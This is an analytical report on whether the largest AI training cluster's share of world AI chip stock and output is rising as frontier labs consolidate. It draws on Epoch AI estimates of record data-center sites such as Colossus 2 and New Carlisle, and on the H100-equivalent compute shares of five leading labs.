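# Will the largest AI training cluster take a growing share of the world's AI chips as fewer labs train frontier models?

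## What the question asks and how to measure it

AI developers train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in large data centers. Chipmakers produce more of this computing power each year, and part of it goes into the largest cluster used for training. Forecasters can combine that cluster's share with an estimate of future chip production to estimate how large the largest training run could be. Only a handful of organisations, the frontier developers, train models close in scale to the largest of the day. If their number falls, the same supply divided among fewer labs would leave more chips for each, which could increase the largest cluster's share of the world's chips. That depends on how labs use their chips, since a lab with more of them need not put them in one place or train one model on them.

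### Chips, sites and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), mostly made by Nvidia. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that a GPU performs many calculations at once, unlike an ordinary processor. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do similar work with more specialized designs.

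Developers use accelerators to train models and to run them. During training, a model makes predictions about data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. Running the trained model to answer questions or do other work is called inference. A training run is one complete training job, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and broadest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

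Developers train one model on many chips to finish sooner. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 8-bit numbers now common in training. At that speed, an illustrative run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 1,600 years and 100,000 of them just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A developer could use a smaller cluster and train for longer, but a model that took years to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

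*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to bigger and faster installations. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when models are used, so labs may now have less reason to build one enormous machine.

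A cluster is a group of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training job. A site is a data center campus in one place. The question is about clusters, but nearly all the public data are about sites, because satellite images can show buildings and cooling equipment but not networks. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates supply much of the evidence, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), even if no network connects them.

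Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to define a single cluster: chips in one building, chips on one campus, chips within a fixed distance of each other, or any chips that can train a large model together, however far apart. The last comes closest to what matters, but it requires information about network connections that companies almost never publish. They chose the campus. Chips on one campus may lack the network for a large training run, but Pilz and colleagues judged that this would be cheap to fix, at perhaps 10–20% of the cluster's total cost.

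A single campus can also be too narrow a boundary for a cluster, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips in several campuses. This multi-site training does not always work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI lab xAI, ran into delays when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. It also had to deal with an aging network and a mixture of chip generations. The largest site is therefore an acceptable proxy for the largest cluster only while most large training runs stay within one campus.

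### Adding up different chips

A share needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator deliveries, calculates it as follows:

*H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)*

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major labs now train with them.

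The unit is based on the speeds listed on specification sheets, and chips differ in how much of that speed they deliver in practice. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AMD's MI300X, which is faster than the H100 on paper but, according to one industry assessment, less useful for large-scale training because its software is weaker. The unit understates Nvidia's H20 for some inference work, where the chip matches the H100 thanks to fast memory, despite having about a seventh of its raw speed. The unit is good enough for comparing training sites, as long as both the site and the world total are measured in it. Some older studies, including the one by Pilz and colleagues, track 16-bit performance instead, and a ratio that mixes the two measures is worthless.

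The "world total" can mean output or stock. Output is the computing power of the chips sold in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Stock is the total of all chips sold so far. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered and does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that older chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. Chips can take weeks or months to install after delivery, so comparing running sites with delivered chips slightly understates the sites' share.

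The choice between output and stock can change the answer. If output multiplies by a steady factor *g* each year, the stock equals the latest year's output times *g*/(*g* − 1). With output tripling annually, the stock is 1.5 times the last year's output; with output doubling, it is twice that. A site that holds 5% of the stock is then as large as 7.5% of a year's output in the world of tripling and 10% in the world of doubling. A slowdown in chip production would in time produce that rise from 7.5% to 10% by itself, with nobody having concentrated anything. (The ratio to output is also only a comparison of sizes, since a site may contain chips from earlier years.)

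Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. In late November 2026, the largest site by computing power, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.1 million H100e. Dividing the second figure by the first would not give a useful estimate of the site's share, because the world's stock kept growing in the months between.

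### Owners and users

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that trains models on it. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the two main patterns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for instance, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier labs get only some of them. The others have different uses, such as serving Google's cloud customers and choosing advertisements.

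Developer share here means the share of the world's AI compute that one developer uses, rented or owned, for research, training and inference together. It measures use rather than ownership because the user decides whether the chips train one model or answer questions. Ownership figures can be very misleading about the size of training clusters, since a cloud company could own a third of the world's chips and rent them to a thousand customers, none of whom could train a frontier model.

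### An identity and an invented merger

Suppose one developer has the largest site to itself. Call the part of its compute that stands there its site fraction. Then:

*largest-cluster share = developer share × site fraction*

By definition, a site's share of the world's compute equals its developer's share of the world's compute times the site's share of the developer's compute. This holds for either stock or output, as long as both shares use the same measure.

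Suppose the world has 10 million H100e and a lab uses 20% of them, or 2 million. The lab keeps a quarter of those, or 500,000, at its largest site, which is also the largest in the world. That site holds 20% × 25% = 5% of the world's stock.

When several developers share a site, the product has to be divided by the portion of the site that the developer uses. If the lab used only half of that site, its site fraction would be 12.5%, and 20% × 12.5% ÷ 0.5 again gives 5%. This correction is useful in practice because Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's own lab, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that the portions are often secret.

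A parallel identity covers the training run:

*one run's share = developer share × run fraction*

The run fraction is the share of a developer's compute used for one training run. If the lab trains its biggest model on 300,000 of its 2 million H100e, the run fraction is 15% and the run occupies 3% of the world's stock while it lasts. If that run lasts three months, it uses less than 4% of the lab's compute over the year. The run fraction can be higher than the site fraction when a run spans several sites, and it may be far lower when a lab uses its largest site mostly to serve customers.

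Now let the lab merge with a second one exactly like it. The merged company uses 40% of the world's compute from the first day. The largest site still has 500,000 H100e, because a merger contract does not install any chips, and it still holds 5% of the stock. What has changed is the site fraction, which drops from 25% to 12.5%. (If the two old sites happened to be close enough to link, the company could get a cluster of a million without building anything, though the largest site would be no bigger.)

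Some time later, the world's stock has doubled to 20 million H100e, and the merged lab, still at 40%, has 8 million. The largest-cluster share now depends on what the lab has built in the meantime.

| Situation | World stock | Lab's compute | Largest site | Site fraction | Largest-cluster share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 10 million | 2 million | 0.5 million | 25% | 5% |
| Day of the merger | 10 million | 4 million | 0.5 million | 12.5% | 5% |
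| Later, chips spread over many sites | 20 million | 8 million | 0.8 million | 10% | 4% |
| Later, largest site grows with the world | 20 million | 8 million | 1 million | 12.5% | 5% |
| Later, old site fraction restored | 20 million | 8 million | 2 million | 25% | 10% |

The largest cluster's share doubles only if the company quadruples its largest site while the world's stock doubles. In general, if consolidation multiplies the leading developer's share by some factor, the largest cluster's share rises only if the site fraction falls by less than that factor. Here the factor is two, so the largest cluster's share stays the same if the site fraction falls to 12.5%.

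There are reasons to expect some fall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, which all compete for the same chips. A merged lab inherits both labs' customers, and the chips used to serve them can be almost anywhere, so they don't have to be in the largest cluster.

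Something close to the merger happened in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported. Anthropic's developer share rose once it began to use the site, but in Epoch AI's record the site had the same computing power after the deal as before. Compute can change hands in weeks, faster than the months or years it takes to construct new buildings.

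### Two claims to test

The expectation that fewer labs will mean a growing share of chips for the largest cluster combines two claims. The first is that frontier development is consolidating. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the usual argument that the fixed costs of training favour firms that can finance huge projects or reserve capacity years ahead. Their advantage then grows, because compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. On the other side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many projects have become less dependent on large central installations because of training across scattered machines and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. This helps poorer developers follow the leaders, though distillation alone cannot put them at the frontier because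 it needs a stronger model to copy. Both arguments describe mechanisms, and only counts and measurements can settle which has prevailed.

Consolidation here can mean either a fall in the number of frontier developers or a rise in the leading few's share of compute, and one can happen without the other. If a lab with 1% of the world's compute stops training frontier models and a bank rents its chips, there is one fewer frontier developer, but the leading few's share doesn't change.

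The other claim is that consolidation, where it occurs, increases the largest cluster's share of world output. A rise in that share would not be enough to establish this. In the invented world, the original lab's largest cluster could have grown from 5% to 10% of the stock without any merger if the lab had put half of its chips at one site instead of a quarter. Distinguishing this from consolidation requires separate evidence on each developer's share of the world's chips and on the fraction of its chips at its largest site.

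## The largest sites measured against world chip output

Since September 2024, the largest AI data center has held between about 2% and 3.5% of the AI computing power sold worldwide. Its share jumped in June 2026, when SpaceX doubled the capacity of Colossus 2, and then slipped as chipmakers delivered more chips. Both the largest site's capacity and the world's supply have grown very fast over these two years.

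### The record for a single site

In June 2026, Epoch AI used its database of large AI data centers to estimate that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Companies seldom publish how many chips a site contains, so for most sites the researchers have to infer the number from what they can observe.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number of chips at a site from its cooling equipment. Analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this shows roughly how much power the computing equipment can draw. The analysts then divide that power by the amount needed for each chip and its share of the server. They usually infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had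 recently bought, and they check their work against building permits, air-quality permits for generators, and company statements. Where they had another estimate for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. The method can still produce large errors. The analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

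Some sites are easier to measure. SpaceX described Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches that filing to satellite images and gives a count of about 110,000 Nvidia chips by October 2025, another 110,000 by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100e, so the 440,000 chips come to about 1.1 million H100e. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 megawatts of computing, close to what that many chips would need.

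To measure growth, Epoch AI took the largest site at each date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its capacity:

*ln C = a + bt*

Here *C* is the record in H100e and *t* is time in years. The record grows by a factor of *e^b* each year, which came to 3.3. The method description mentions ten past records, but the published data mark nine as observed. The table lists those nine, followed by Colossus 2, which was still a projection at the time.

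| Date | Record holder | Chip owner | H100e in the June 2026 series | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | Google | 80,000 | |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (then xAI) | 100,000 | |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (then xAI) | 200,000 | |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | |
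| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 419,000, so not a record |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 419,000, so not a record |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,100,000 | 1,112,000, reached in mid-June |

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, shows how easily a record can be revised away. Meta built part of the site out of weatherproof tents, and in May 2026 several of them looked structurally complete from above. Infrared drone video on 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four tents in one group of six. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) therefore puts the site at 536,000 H100e at the end of August and moves the date for reaching about 770,000 from May to the end of November. The June analysis had assumed that dates for record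 sites would be right to within three months about 80% of the time, but this date moved by six months.

In the same analysis, the researchers assumed that the capacity estimates for these sites were within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time. They ran 1,000 simulations, each time randomly altering the sizes and dates, identifying the record holders again and refitting the line. The 5th and 95th percentiles for annual growth were 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. They call this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval.

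New Carlisle, in Indiana, set three of the records, but it is hard to measure. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model does not cover it. The site uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI is less confident in its sales figures for Trainium than for any other chip it tracks. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) now puts the site at 818,000 H100e. The New Carlisle figures rely more on permits and third-party reporting.

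Without the two Prometheus records, and with Colossus 2 added in mid-June, the same kind of fit gives growth of about 3.7-fold a year. The end points alone give 3.9-fold a year between September 2024 and June 2026. Both rates leave out the time since then. No site had passed Colossus 2's June figure by 27 November 2026, so growth from September 2024 to that date was 2.9-fold a year.

On that day, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100e, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 1.019 million, New Carlisle at 818,000, Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000 and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, at 637,000. Three days later Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million. The increase may be a scheduled step in the site's timeline rather than an observed change. In the same update Prometheus rose to 770,000, exactly the figure projected almost two months earlier for 30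 November. An expansion at Colossus 2 around then is still plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had expected 1.4 million H100e there in 2026. If the higher figure is right, growth since September 2024 is 3.3-fold a year, the same as in the June estimate.

The database could also be missing a larger site. It covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in June, and by 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The researchers looked for the biggest sites first and have not found one larger than Colossus 2 in their wider search. Most of their sites are in the United States, but the large Asian sites they have examined are well short of Colossus 2's size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the largest listed site in Malaysia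 has about half its power. A missing site from 2024 would affect the trend more, because a higher starting point would mean slower growth since then.

### Growth in the world's supply

World output of AI chips has also grown several-fold a year, though less steadily. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand for computing power that year, just as Nvidia was introducing the H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

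Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, was higher, at 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI fitted one line to all the quarters from the start of 2022, so the 2023 surge raised the average. In its data, sales rose 5.9-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, from about 91,000 H100e to 534,000. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they rose from 0.9 million to 3.9 million, or 2.6-fold a year.

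Gaps in the early data may have added a little to the January figure. The database includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the chips in early 2024. But the median estimates in its own table give them about 25% of the computing power for the same period, so the effect may be larger than Epoch AI expected.

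Over roughly the same period, the record site grew 3.3-fold a year and world output grew 2.5-fold a year. Taken at face value, these rates mean the largest site's share of a year's output would be growing by about 30% a year. Given the simulated range for the record site, the share could be doing anything from falling 8% a year to doubling annually. The published growth rate for world output is also 3.3-fold a year, but this match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the share has been constant, because the output figure includes 2022 and 2023, before the series of record sites begins.

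The world's stock of chips has grown a little faster than output since 2024. The medians in the sales database add up to 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023, 6.9 million a year later and 12.6 million in mid-2025. Epoch AI put the total at 20.2 million at the end of 2025, which fits its statement in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the stock tripled that year. Its *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026, which implies a stock of about 33 million.

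The stock of AI chips has grown faster than output because it was so small when the boom began in 2023. In early 2024 it was still small compared with quarterly sales, so each quarter added a large percentage to it. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

### The share

The next table divides each record by the world totals. The stock on each date is calculated from the quarterly medians, assuming a constant rate of sales within each quarter. For the first half of 2026, it is based on the 33 million above. The November rows are extrapolated, assuming output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. At least one large producer has grown at that rate, as Google's TPU shipments rose from 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

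One column compares each site with the chips sold up to three months earlier, to allow time for installation. Epoch AI generally assumes this lag. The last column compares each site with the previous 12 months' output instead of the stock.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | World stock | Share of stock | Share of stock, three-month lag | Relative to past year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
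| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 4.5 million | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 8.3 million | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 12.4 million | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 17 million | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 19.8 million | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 25 million | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
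| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 32 million | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 49 million | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Colossus 2, if expanded | 1,475,000 | 49 million | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The largest site's share of the world's AI chip stock hardly changed through 2025. The largest site in December 2025 was almost five times the size of the largest in September 2024, while the stock grew more than fourfold. The share rose in the first half of 2026, mostly on one date in June, when Colossus 2's expansion raised it from about 2.2%, held by New Carlisle, to 3.5%.

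From then on the share fell, because Colossus 2 stayed the same size while the world's stock grew by about half. At recent growth rates, a site that stops expanding loses half its share in under nine months. A series that includes only the dates of new records therefore records the share only at its peaks. A table ending in June 2026 would show a rise of more than half since September 2024, but extending it to 27 November would leave almost no rise.

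These estimates are too uncertain to show a trend in the share of the stock. If the estimate of New Carlisle's size in December 2025 is off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, the share at that date could be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.1%. That range includes every other figure in the column except the June 2026 peak. Most of the sales estimates for individual chips could also be off by about half in either direction, though some of that error would raise or lower the whole column without changing the pattern over time. The peak is fairly reliable because it comes from a disclosed chip count, but the share fell again as more chips were delivered over the next few months.

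The largest site's share of a year's chip output rose more steeply than its share of the total stock. It doubled from 2.8% in September 2024 to 5.7% in June 2026, and on 27 November it was still a third higher than in September 2024. The slowdown in chip production explains part of the increase to June and nearly all of what remained in November. The stock was 1.25 times the past year's output in September 2024 and about 1.6 times in the second half of 2026, so a site with a constant share of the stock would have grown by about 30% relative to output.

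The combined share of the five largest sites is less sensitive to one company's construction schedule. At the end of 2025, the five largest sites in the database had about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world's stock. On 27 November 2026, the five largest had 4.4 million, or 9%. Four of the five were the same sites, and all four had grown much larger, yet the group's share had barely changed. In an earlier count, Epoch AI found that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered by then.

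### The years before 2024

Two years is a short period for finding a trend when a new record is set only every few months. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, as the number of chips in a leading system and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but within about five years xAI had built Colossus 1 with 200,000.

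The chips became more numerous and more expensive. According to Epoch AI's summary of the research, the cost of acquiring a leading system doubled every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold growth a year. Most of the growth in performance therefore came from spending more money, and the rest came from cheaper computing power.

The installed base of Nvidia chips grew nearly as fast as the leading systems. Epoch AI estimated that its total computing power had risen about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, their share of the installed base would have increased by about 9% a year, or 65% over six years. But rounding in the two growth rates alone means the six-year increase could be anywhere from less than 30% to about 110%.

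The two studies also differ in coverage. The installed-base figure leaves out Google's TPUs and all of Nvidia's other rivals, and if their stock grew faster than Nvidia's, growth in the world's stock may have matched or exceeded that of the leading systems. The supercomputer dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, and it measures performance at 16-bit precision, so its growth rate is not directly comparable with that of the later 8-bit series. These numbers are consistent with a modest rise in the largest systems' share before 2025, but hard to reconcile with a large one. For the share to double every two years, for example, leading systems would have had to grow about 3.3-fold a year while the installed base grew 2.3-fold.

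### When a site is not a training cluster

All these shares rest on the assumption that the largest site is the largest training cluster. This was roughly true of Colossus 1 in early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February, when the site had 200,000. This suggests that at least three-quarters of the chips could work together, and that the cluster held around 1.8% of the world's stock, compared with 2.4% for the whole site.

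New Carlisle, by contrast, is part of Project Rainier, a network of Amazon data centers that Anthropic uses. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Rainier had a million Trainium2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of them were used for inference. A million of these chips equal about 670,000 H100e. If all of Rainier counts as one cluster, it had 3.8% of the world's stock in October 2025, compared with 2.2% at Fairwater Atlanta, the largest single site. If only the chips used for training count, its share was below 1.9%.

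The same uncertainty applies to most of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that owners can divide a data center among several users or run many jobs there at once. The share of a site used to serve customers can also grow without changing its listed capacity. None of Colossus 2's three users has published how many of the site's chips it can use for a single model.

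## How much of the world's AI compute the leading labs use

At the end of 2025, five American developers together used roughly 30% to 50% of the world's AI compute, and the largest of them probably used 9% to 15%. These shares limit the size of any training cluster, because a lab can't train on chips it neither owns nor rents. They are harder to estimate than the sizes of the largest sites, because satellite images of a data center don't show who rents its chips.

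### The five labs in December 2025

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the computing power available to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). For each lab, it runs a statistical model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

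Turning these estimates into shares requires a world total of running chips, which depends on how long new chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of 20 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
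|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 31% | 38% | 51% |

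The range from 31% to 51% is a little too wide at both ends. The low end is too low because it divides the labs' chips in operation by all the chips sold, some of which are not yet installed. The high end is too high because the Google and Meta estimates typically assume an installation lag of about three months, and they would be smaller with a lag of six. Applying the same lag to those two fleets and to the world gives a share of about 36% with no lag, 38% with three months and 47% with six.

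Uncertainty about how much compute the labs use matters at least as much. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the labs' true total would probably be between 5.2 million and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of 16 million.

You's May 2026 estimate used a rougher method and reached a similar answer. He put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at under 4 million H100e, or 20% to 30% of the world's running compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's chips, and he guessed that their frontier labs used half of those, which added roughly 15%. The five labs therefore probably had less than half of the total. The two estimates share much of their evidence, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

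### How the estimates work

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. It reported the electrical power of its computing fleet as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because a megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100 equivalents, while a megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips provides about 1,210.

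OpenAI's figures may include cooling and other building loads as well as computing equipment. Epoch AI gives this only a 10% chance, but it would lower the estimate for 2025 to just over 1 million H100e. A separate calculation supports the higher estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year.

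The estimate of Anthropic's computing power is based on one by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of the power. Those chips deliver roughly a quarter less computing power per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet, but raising their share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

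The estimate is consistent with what is known about Amazon's sites. Campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs. The estimate is less consistent with Anthropic's cloud spending, which was reportedly 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, although the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power. Possible explanations are that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that its chips were cheaper.

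For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Google owns, about 5 million H100e, and reduces this to 3.4 million for the installation lag. It then has to decide how much of the rest belongs to DeepMind:

*DeepMind's compute = Google's running compute × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal)*

Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, which includes companies' use of Gemini models as well as rentals to outsiders. The model assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which comes to 46% of the whole, or 1.58 million H100e. Those two percentages don't come from Google and involve a lot of guesswork. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's compute. If the cloud business takes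 half, only about 10% is left for DeepMind's consumer products, advertising and everything else, so Google's figure, SemiAnalysis's or both are probably off.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of its own in operation and used many of them to recommend posts and advertisements. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said these recommender systems used 50–60% of its GPUs, while SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to its frontier lab. Epoch AI's median estimate of the lab's share was just over half, with a range of 33% to 80%. Epoch AI called the result "vibe-sy" and added a small amount for rented chips.

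SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centers. These had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and other sites and cloud rentals probably added around 60,000. The documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Cloud companies also sell access to both labs' models and run them on chips that the labs may not control. Anthropic pays for this capacity, so the estimate for Anthropic includes it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so the estimate for OpenAI leaves them out. Including them could make OpenAI's total up to 25% larger. Leaving out chips like these is better for judging the size of a training cluster,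 because a lab can't switch them from serving customers to training.

### What everyone else does with AI chips

If the world had 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, about 9.9 million of them were outside the five labs. Google's internal uses other than DeepMind took around 0.7 million by the median estimates, and Meta's recommender systems about 0.8 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the chips sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which would be another 0.8 million or so in operation. (This excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that they rented abroad.)

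Nobody has published a breakdown of the remaining 7.5 million or so H100e, nearly half of the world's total. You suggests that some of it goes to smaller language-model developers and to companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other likely uses include image, audio and video generation, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power those labs use.

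So a leading lab has a lot of room to grow without displacing another frontier developer. For example, it could outbid an image-generation company for a contract, which would raise its share of AI compute without changing the number of frontier developers. This might be slow and expensive, because long-term contracts already cover much of the world's cloud capacity.

### The labs' share is rising

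All five labs' compute grew during 2025, and four labs' compute clearly grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The next table compares the median estimate of each lab's compute at the end of 2024 and 2025 with all the chips sold by then. The world total includes chips that were sold but not yet installed, so the shares in the table are lower than the best estimates of the labs' share of running compute.

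| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | Growth | Share of chips sold, 2024 | Share of chips sold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Meta's frontier lab | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold | 3.6% | 5.0% |
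| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2-fold | 21% | 31% |
| World | 6,900,000 | 20,000,000 | 2.9-fold | | |

A rise in the leading labs' share of compute from 21% to 31% in one year would be substantial consolidation, but the evidence for the size of the increase is weak. Google did not disclose its cloud split for 2024, so Epoch AI extrapolated DeepMind's portion backwards and called the result "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's 2024 figure could be from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e, and Meta's from 124,000 to 480,000.

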